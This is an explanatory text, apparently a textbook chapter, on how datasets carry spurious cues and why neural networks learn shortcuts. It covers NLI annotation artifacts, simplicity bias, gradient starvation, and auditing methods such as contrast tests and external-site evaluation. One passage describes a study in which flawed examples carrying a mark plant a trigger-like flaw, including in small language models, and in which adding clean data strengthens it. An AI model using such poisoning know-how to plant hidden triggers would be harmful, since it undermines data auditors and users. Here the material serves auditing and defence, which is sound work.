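For some datasets, researchers ask people to write the cases. The best-studied example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. These three labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed paid workers photo captions as premises and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind, which produced about 550,000 labelled pairs.

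The label describes the relation between two sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

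Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. Automatically generated data can also contain spurious correlations. On one dataset that a program had generated from templates, the network reached 86.6% without the premise, above the best published result of 80.6%.

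The clues come from shortcuts the workers took. An easy way to contradict a caption is to add "nobody" or "no", or to write that someone is sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. For a neutral sentence, workers often added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For an entailed sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped a detail, so entailed sentences tend to be short. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the instructions, whose single example paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of entailment.

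*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MultiNLI the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for examples with the word "never" as for those without it. If a third of the examples without "never" are contradictions, their odds are 0.5, and the odds with "never" are 1.43, a probability of 59%. A logistic regression with this word as its only feature would give it a weight of ln 2.86, or 1.05, although the word alone does not make two sentences conflict.

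Models given both sentences benefited from the clues too. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into cases that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and cases that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues, though some of the gap may exist because the second group is harder. A model using only the classifier's clues would have made the same mistakes and scored near zero on the second group, so the full models must also have learned a good deal about the relation between the sentences.

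Every label in these examples can be correct, because the fault is in the mix of examples. Deleting the easy ones doesn't necessarily fix it. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "no", of which 70 are contradictions, 15 are neutral and 15 are entailed. Deleting all 70 contradictions would create a new false rule, that a hypothesis containing "no" is never a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clue across the labels instead, which here means keeping 15 of the 70.

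### What later language datasets changed

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) changed the writers' task. Given a passage and a label, they had to write a hypothesis that a trained model would misclassify. Other people then checked that the label was right. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model for the next round, so writers could no longer fool the model by repeating a habit it had already learned to exploit.

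The old clues no longer helped on the new test sets, where a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33%, and guessing scores 33%. But a hypothesis-only model trained on the new data scored 51%, 43% and 42% on the three rounds, so the writers had left some new clues. The low scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because the test sets contain only cases that had fooled a model. On the last two rounds, the full model did only slightly better than one without the premise (48.9% against 46.3%, and 44.4% against 42.8%).

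Replacing the workers with language models made the problem worse. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the original SNLI instructions to three models. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86% accuracy on sentences from Mistral 7b, 91% on those from Llama-2 and 96% on those from GPT-4, compared with 72% on the human ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total.

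Auditing the labels would not have revealed this. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for the human dataset. The three models are now old, and newer ones may write more varied sentences, but the same easy test would show whether they do.

### Drawing how each case got into the dataset

An audit can begin on paper. Write down the label, the features, whatever influences them, and a box for "this case is in the dataset". Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. Then trace every path that connects a feature to the label, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Two rules determine whether a path creates an association:

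- Where two arrows on the path point into the same variable, that variable blocks the path. It stops blocking if the dataset selects cases by that variable or by one of its consequences, or if the model includes either as a feature.
- Any other variable on the path lets the association through, unless the model includes it or every case has the same value for it.

In the drug example, the path is dose ← severity → health, and adding severity to the model blocks it. In the hospital example, the path is condition A → admission ← condition B, and selecting on admission opens it. Adding features to the model wouldn't close it again, so the researcher needs data on some people who weren't admitted. The SNLI diagram has an arrow from the label to the words of the hypothesis, because the workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence. That path bypasses the premise, and anyone who had drawn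 the diagram in advance could have predicted the 2018 results.

The diagram depends on what its author knows, and much of that knowledge isn't in the data. The auditor therefore has to ask the data collectors which machine they used, who decided to record each case, and whether any part of the procedure changed when they suspected a particular answer.

### Training on inputs that should be useless

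The hypothesis-only test, which researchers call a partial-input baseline, works for any kind of data. They train a model on the input without the part that should be necessary, then compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label. For photographs, the remaining input could be the background with the object cut out. For medical records, it could be the time of each entry or the pattern of missing values. The test set needs to be large enough to rule out luck. With 1,000 cases, if the most common label is correct a third of the time, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a score of 37% or more is unlikely to be chance.

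A score above the baseline means that the remaining input carries information about the label. That information may be legitimate. Poliak and colleagues note that a hypothesis can be implausible given common knowledge about the world, and a model may reasonably use this. The next step is to find out what kind of information it is by listing the words or values that go with each label. In SNLI, the listed words plainly reflect writing habits. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the top clues to contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

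A dataset may still contain spurious clues even if a model given only part of each input scores at the baseline, because some clues are visible only when the parts are together. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With equal numbers of each label, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailed. Only a model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis can use this clue.

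### Predicting which dataset a case comes from

Torralba and Efros also compared datasets with a game, *Name That Dataset*. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets to identify which one a new image came from. If all twelve were fair samples of the visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with modern networks and much larger collections from the internet, using a million training images from each. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) then investigated what the networks had used to tell the datasets apart.

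| Year | Task | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 12 datasets | 39% | 8% |
| 2011 | cars cut out of the images of 5 datasets | 61% | 20% |
| 2024 | 3 datasets | 84.7% | 33.3% |
| 2024 | the same 3 datasets, human participants | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| 2024 | 6 datasets | 69.2% | 16.7% |
| 2024 | 3 random parts of one dataset | about 33% | 33.3% |
| 2026 | the 3 datasets of 2024, only the detail lost in resizing | 88–89% | 33.3% |
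| 2026 | the same 3 datasets, images grouped by content | 47% | 33.3% |

The control used random parts of one dataset. Networks could memorise which part each training image came from, but this didn't help them classify new images, so the high scores reflect real differences between the collections. These differences are also easy to learn, since a network with only 7,000 weights scored 72.4% on the three datasets.

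Researchers disagree about what the differences are. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy stayed above 75%. They concluded that the networks relied on more than technical traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou noticed that the three collections have images of different original sizes, and that resizing them to a common size leaves traces that survive these treatments. They tested the trained networks on artificial textures with no content. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 1,000 textures that started at 100 × 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained new networks on images that they had first shrunk further and then enlarged, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

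These experiments show that much of the accuracy comes from image size, but how much comes from content is uncertain. The 47% figure comes from sorting images into three groups with a general-purpose vision model that was not trained on the dataset labels. It probably understates the differences in content, because images may group by subject even if each dataset has its own mix of subjects, although trying up to ten groups changed little. Some differences are visible. Among the correctly grouped images, one dataset consists mostly of people and interiors, another of product pictures, and the third of outdoor scenes.

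In an audit, technical traces matter as much as differences in content, because a model can use either. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Wachinger and colleagues in which a classifier identified the source of brain scans with 71.5% accuracy. A recognisable source does harm only if it is correlated with the label. Suppose a model can tell the two hospitals in the scanner example apart 90% of the time. Guessing "diseased" whenever a scan looks like the specialist hospital's is then right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. If half the patients at both hospitals had the disease, the same rule would be right 50% of the time. The auditor should therefore count the labels from each source before training and, if the proportions differ between sources, collect or resample cases until they match.

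A model may not use a pattern that correlates with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns in the MultiNLI dataset, such as negation words, and kept ten that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. To find out which patterns a trained classifier used, they had a language model remove each one from example sentences without changing the correct label, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. They tested BERT, a language model from 2018, and RoBERTa, a later version with a better training procedure. Both had trained on the same examples, but BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six.

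## Why training relies on the easier feature

A spurious correlation in the data does harm only if the model learns to rely on it. This often happens, either because the spurious feature, or shortcut, raises accuracy on the dataset or because the network learns it more easily than the core feature, whose relation to the label holds wherever the model will be used.

### When the shortcut raises accuracy

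Suppose a core feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases, and a cue, such as the background of a photograph, agrees in 95%. Both take the values +1 and −1, the two labels are equally common, and among cases with the same label the feature and the cue are independent. The best logistic model then has these weights:

weight on the core feature = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20

weight on the cue = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

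The two disagree in 14% of cases. The score is then 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74 in the cue's favour, a probability of 68%, so the model always gives the cue's answer. Its accuracy depends entirely on where it is used:

| Setting | Model with both | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| The cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| The cue is random | 50% | 90% |
| The cue is reversed | 5% | 90% |

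Training worked correctly, since no other model does better on this data. A builder who compares the two models by held-out accuracy will therefore pick the one that fails elsewhere. Several weaker cues can have the same effect. Two independent cues that each agree with the label 80% of the time get weights of 1.39 each, and their combined weight exceeds that of the core feature.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that, during training, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks and, during deployment, carries none. The cue in this example fits that definition, but it would not if the core feature agreed with the label every time, because the cue would then add no information. The best model could then ignore the cue, but networks often rely on such a cue anyway.

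### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. The boundary needs one piece if positive cases have values above zero and negative cases have values below, but four if the two classes alternate in five bands. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test cases, which breaks its link to the label, and checked whether the predictions got worse.

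One dataset had a single one-cut feature and 249 five-band features. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 249 made no difference. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy on the rest, so the network could have learned them. In another dataset, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

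The bias can also lower held-out accuracy. When the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, networks still used only the simple one and scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and none changed this result.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, so researchers demonstrate the bias on artificial datasets like these, where features are easy to define. In an ordinary photograph, nobody can count the cuts that a bird's shape requires. The experiments therefore show that extreme simplicity bias can happen, but not how often it does.

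### Gradient starvation

A model with two weights can show the mechanism. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, the core feature equals the label, and the cue equals three times the label. The cue is easier to learn because changing its weight moves the score three times as far as the same change to the core feature's weight. As in the pneumonia model, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error and the feature's value, so if both weights start at zero, the cue's weight is always three times the core feature's.

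Once the weights have reached 0.5 and 1.5, a positive case scores 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5, and 4.5 of that comes from the cue. The model gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%. Its error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so the next step changes the weights about 75 times less than the first one did. Training has almost stopped, and the core weight stays near 0.5. If the cue is reversed, the score becomes 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and the model is wrong every time even though the core feature still predicts the label perfectly.

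*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that a stronger feature starves a weaker one under the simplifying assumptions that the network is so wide that its output is a linear function of its weights, there are two classes, and only two features interact.

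They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps the model's predictions less confident, which leaves some error that other features can reduce. In a two-dimensional demonstration, a network that had ignored one axis began to use both. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser had not achieved this. However, the remedy would not help in the two-weight example, because the cue and the core feature agree in every training case. The ratio of their weights stays at 3 to 1 whatever the penalty on the output, and only cases in which the two features disagree can change it.

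Those exceptions have to be common to prevent the shortcut from taking an early lead. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition under which a wide network learns the shortcut first:

shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

Here α is the share of training cases in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In the two-weight model, the strengths are the squares of the feature sizes, 9 and 1, so the shortcut leads when it agrees with the label in at least 56% of cases. The result covers only the early part of training. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, Fazla and Hashemi found the same order in a standard image network, whose response to the background levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird.

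While the model relies on the shortcut, the exceptions have a high loss and all other cases have a low one. A label-cleaning rule that takes high loss as a sign of a wrong label would therefore treat a waterbird on land as a labelling error and might delete the evidence that could correct the model.

### A proof for a network with a hidden layer

The two-weight model has no hidden units and cannot combine features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that can. The label is positive if two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ and negative if they match, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither input alone predicts the label, so the network must combine them. A third input is a cue that agrees with the label in all but a small share λ of cases. The rest of the d inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer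 and trains on a fresh batch of cases at each step.

Training goes through three phases:

1. Almost immediately, each hidden unit's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the unit's weight in the final sum, so every unit pushes the answer towards the cue.
2. The cue weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 if there are 10,000 inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's answers follow the cue.
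3. For the rest of training, which is most of it, the network is confidently right about the cases that fit the cue. Their errors shrink, the cue weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

As the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on cases that fit the cue and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the training data would be enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR if the cue were absent.

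The proof requires the exceptions to become rarer as inputs are added, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. If their share stays fixed, the outcome can be better. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, when exceptions were common enough, several units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. Other units still followed the cue, which the network never fully unlearned.

A simplified calculation for a single unit suggests why. The cue stops growing when its contribution to the log-odds reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). With 5% exceptions, this is 2.94, the cue's weight in the opening example. Errors on the exceptions then make the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the core feature grows about four times more slowly when exceptions are ten times rarer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a whole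 network.

### Shortcuts as the patterns a network learns fastest

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the preference through the shape of the data. In a very wide network, the output splits into separate patterns over the inputs, known as eigenfunctions. Training with squared error learns each one at its own speed, set by a number called its eigenvalue:

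remaining error = initial error × e^(−step size × eigenvalue × time)

By the time the error on a pattern with eigenvalue 10 has fallen by 90%, the error on a pattern with eigenvalue 1 has fallen by 21%. In a linear network trained on clustered data, the patterns that point towards the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. When most training cases share a shortcut, those cases form the largest clusters, so the network learns the shortcut first.

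Speed would matter little if longer training evened things out, but Lim and colleagues show that it need not. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of the final weight on the direction of a cluster is:

final weight = share × length / (spread + share × length²)

The share is the cluster's proportion of the data, the length is the distance of its centre from zero, and the spread is the average variance within clusters. When the length and spread are both 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.02. With no spread, both would get a weight of 1, so the shortcut's lasting advantage comes from both the imbalance and the ordinary variation within clusters.

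The same analysis shows the limits of spectral decoupling. With squared error, its penalty on outputs does not move the decision boundary. With the logarithmic loss, a very strong penalty moves the boundary to where squared error would have put it, and that boundary still favours the shortcut.

These proofs cover linear networks and round, bell-shaped clusters, and the result about speed also assumes infinite width. Lim and colleagues checked the idea on ResNet-18, a standard image network, and found that shortcut labels matched the network's leading patterns better than the true labels did. But they had chosen the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions, so the check was not independent.

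Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, put more emphasis on randomness in training. They conclude that updating on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the core feature. On coloured digits, their network learned the colour before the digit, and smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour. Their proof assumes the network already contains separate parts for the two features. Smaller batches may be worth trying, but Shah and colleagues varied batch size in their search and their networks still used only the simple feature.

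### Where the shortcut sits in the network

A network that relies on a shortcut may have learned the core feature too. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the less common background for its type. Each of the four combinations of bird type and background type is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

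Researchers trained the same network on several versions of the data and tested each resulting model twice, once on the original images and once on images of birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
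| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on data with no exceptions scored 38.4% when the background could mislead it, but recognised 94% of the birds in the worse group once the background was removed. It had the core feature but gave more weight to the shortcut. Some of its ability to recognise birds may have come from earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many of them.

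Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without earlier training, on images like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half showed a 0 or a 1, and the lower half showed another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then fitted a logistic regression to the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, using data in which the halves varied independently. The regression recovered the lower digits and the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicles, so a network could learn the core feature and still have a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When the upper digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of training images, the regression recovered all three.

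This suggests a cheap repair, which they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network in the usual way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which every group is the same size.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
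| Waterbirds: type of bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: relation between sentences | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fall in every case. As in the opening example, a model that stops using the shortcut loses accuracy where the shortcut works.

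Retraining only the last layer does not always fully correct a network's reliance on the easier feature. Image networks often classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. A standard network classified by shape in 21.4% of such images. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this share to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures produced a share of 81.4%.

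Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the old. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that fresh data changed the geometry of the learned features, but their experiments did not support this. Retraining brought large gains when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but none when the balance was the same. This fits the theory, because fitting a new last layer to data with the same correlation gives the shortcut the same advantage again.

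### Balancing the groups

The balance can also be changed before training. Take 10,000 cases from the opening example, of which 9,500 fit the cue and 500 don't. Hill and colleagues describe three ways to balance classes, and all of them work for groups too:

- Subsetting keeps only 500 of the 9,500 fitting cases, chosen evenly from both labels, which leaves 1,000 cases.
- Upsampling draws each exception 19 times as often as each fitting case.
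- Upweighting multiplies the loss of each exception by 19.

In all three, the cue now agrees with the label half the time, so its best weight is ln 1 = 0. The core weight stays at 2.20, and accuracy is 90% wherever the model is used.

Balancing makes the exceptions very influential, so their labels need checking first. Suppose 5% of cases are true exceptions to the cue and 1% of the original labels are wrong at random. Some cases that fit the cue will then be recorded as exceptions. Recorded exceptions will make up 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.9% of the data, and 16% of them will be mislabelled.

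Balancing also requires someone to know the shortcut and record its value for each case, though methods differ in how many cases need this label. Group DRO, which gives more weight during training to whichever groups are doing worst, needs the group of every training case. Its worst-group accuracy is 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Deep feature reweighting has similar worst-group accuracy but needs groups only for a small validation set.

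Just Train Twice estimates the groups instead. It trains one model, then trains a second with more emphasis on the examples the first got wrong, which it treats as probable exceptions. It scored 86.7% on Waterbirds and 72.6% on MultiNLI. LaBonte and Muthukumar infer from their proof that the first model must train long enough to rely mainly on the shortcut, because its earlier mistakes may be largely unrelated to the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi also work without groups. They score how hard the shortcut and the core feature are to learn in each example and use the scores to select a subset of the data. On Waterbirds, training on a tenth of the data selected this way raised worst-group accuracy by about 11% over ordinary training.

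Such methods still depend on someone suspecting a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all of them use validation data with known groups to choose their settings, even if the training does not. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, a network can do worse on one group because that group's cases are harder for it to learn.

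### When clean data make a flaw worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding correct data can strengthen a flaw. In one experiment, they trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white mark and were wrongly labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the mark as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the mark to the training data, this rose to 60.5%. The network almost never made the mistake on images without the mark.

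Both runs contain the same wrong labels. Without the clean 3s, either the shape or the mark could explain why a marked 3 is labelled "7". The clean 3s rule out the shape, so training shifts weight to the mark. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the increase did not come from having more data.

Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in two small language models. The clean data had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the flawed data but lacked the identifying mark. They explain the pattern with a regression on two features, one for the task and one for the mark. This explanation is incomplete because it cannot account for cases in which enough flawed data taught the behaviour without any clean data. They also constructed all the flawed examples themselves and did not test large models. Still, an auditor who trains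 a model on a suspicious batch alone and sees no harm cannot conclude that the batch is safe to mix with other data.

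## Measuring accuracy where the flaw does not hold

Held-out data usually has the same flaws as the training data, so an auditor has to find, correct or build test cases in which the shortcut fails or the labels are right.

### How a same-source test can rank the wrong model first

Suppose one recognisable kind of case makes up 10% of a dataset. All of these cases are truly positive, but clerks recorded 60% of them as negative. They recorded everything else correctly. One rule always gives the true answer. A second rule gives the same answers, except that it labels every case of this kind negative, as the clerks usually did.

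| Test cases | Correct rule | Rule that copies the error |
|---|---|---|
| Affected cases, recorded labels | 40% | 60% |
| All cases, recorded labels | 94% | 96% |
| All cases, true answers | 100% | 90% |

More test cases would not help. The two rules give different answers only on the affected cases, about 100 in a test set of 1,000, and the worse rule scores higher about 97% of the time. With 10,000 test cases, it scores higher practically every time.

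The wrong rule has higher measured accuracy only if the clerks mislabel more than half of the affected cases. Logarithmic loss has no such threshold. If the clerks miss 30% of the positives, a model that gives the affected cases a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 on them. A model that gives them 99%, which is much closer to the truth, has a higher loss of 1.39.

The same thing can happen when every label is correct, as with the earlier cue that agreed with the label in 95% of cases. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) describes small networks trained to screen radiotherapy requests. They handled every kind of request in their training data but missed every request whose only violation was of one particular rule.

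### Accuracy by subgroup

The easiest test is to split the existing test set by a recorded trait and measure accuracy on each part. This reveals a shortcut if the data include cases where the shortcut fails. If a cue matches the correct label in 95% of cases, a model that always follows it scores 100% on those cases and 0% on the rest. In real data the gaps are smaller. On intensive care records, Gourabathina and colleagues found that an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 80.0%, but only 72.1% on the worst of the groups they had defined by race and gender.

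To expose a flaw, an auditor has to split the test data by a feature related to that flaw. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, tested a commercial system that looks for blood clots in the lungs on 30,678 scans. Its sensitivity, the share of real clots that it flagged, was 86.8% overall and between 83.6% and 88.5% when patients were grouped by race or ethnicity. Sensitivity differed more by clot position. It was 99.3% for large clots that straddle the main artery and 72.9% for those in the smallest branches. The system also found only 65.3% of clots that were not recent. An auditor who checked only the demographic groups would have missed these larger differences.

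Subgroups can also be too small to give a reliable estimate. The 94.4% sensitivity among outpatients under 40 comes from detecting 17 of only 18 clots. If a shortcut has no exceptions in the data, the subgroup that would expose it is empty.

Subgroup accuracy also depends on the recorded labels. In the example above, the auditor would use the split to find the affected cases, but the wrong rule would score higher on them, by 60% to 40%.

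### Relabelled test cases

Correcting the test labels fixes that ranking. To decide between two models, reviewers need to relabel only the cases where the models disagree, because both models score the same on the rest. In the example, that is about 100 of the 1,000 labels. The result shows which model is more accurate but not how accurate it is, since both may be wrong where they agree. As in any label audit, the reviewers need information that the clerks lacked.

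Relabelling catches a model that has learned the clerks' mistakes, but not one that has learned a shortcut from correctly labelled data. If a cue matches the correct label in 95% of cases, a model that follows it still scores 95%, however carefully the labels are reviewed.

### Pairs of cases that differ only in the cue

A contrast test changes the suspected cue in a case, keeps everything else the same, and compares the model's two answers. The correct answer is the same for both versions, so the auditor doesn't need to know it, and wrong labels don't affect the result.

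DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested networks they had trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. X-rays often carry a small marker identifying the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the collections that supplied the positive and negative images. The researchers swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million.

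Any crude edit might change a network's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score more than swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. These results come from one pair of images, so they show that the marker can change the network's answer, but not how often it does.

Researchers can change some cues on the patient instead of editing the image. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a test of a skin cancer detector approved for sale in Europe. Researchers compared the detector's output before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, the purple ink surgeons use, and found that the detector relied partly on the ink.

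A contrast test works only for cues that somebody suspects and can change separately. Nobody can edit a patient's age out of an X-ray without also changing how the bones and heart look. The test also doesn't show whether the model has learned the core feature alongside the cue.

### Data from another site or period

Testing a model on data from elsewhere can expose a cue that nobody has thought of, provided the cue works differently there. In the best-known study of this kind, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or both, and kept Indiana University's images for testing. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai,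 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives each network's AUC on held-out images.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai and NIH together | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored far higher than the others on the combined test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals, using technicians' metal markers and also traces in most parts of the image.

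Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because only the link between hospital and disease had changed. Anyone choosing a network by held-out score alone would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

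A large drop does not always mean a poor model, though. Of the three networks in the table, the one trained on both hospitals had the largest drop outside its training hospitals, yet it had the highest score in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences there are uncertain. An auditor choosing between models should compare their scores at the new site rather than the size of their drops.

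Using data from only one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished the two departments' scans every time. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 networks on data with an even stronger cue. As several published studies had done, they took all 408 positive images from a collection of figures in papers and other online sources, and all 112,120 negative images from the NIH, so any difference between the two collections predicted the label perfectly. They built a second dataset from two collections from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset, losing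 about half of their advantage over guessing.

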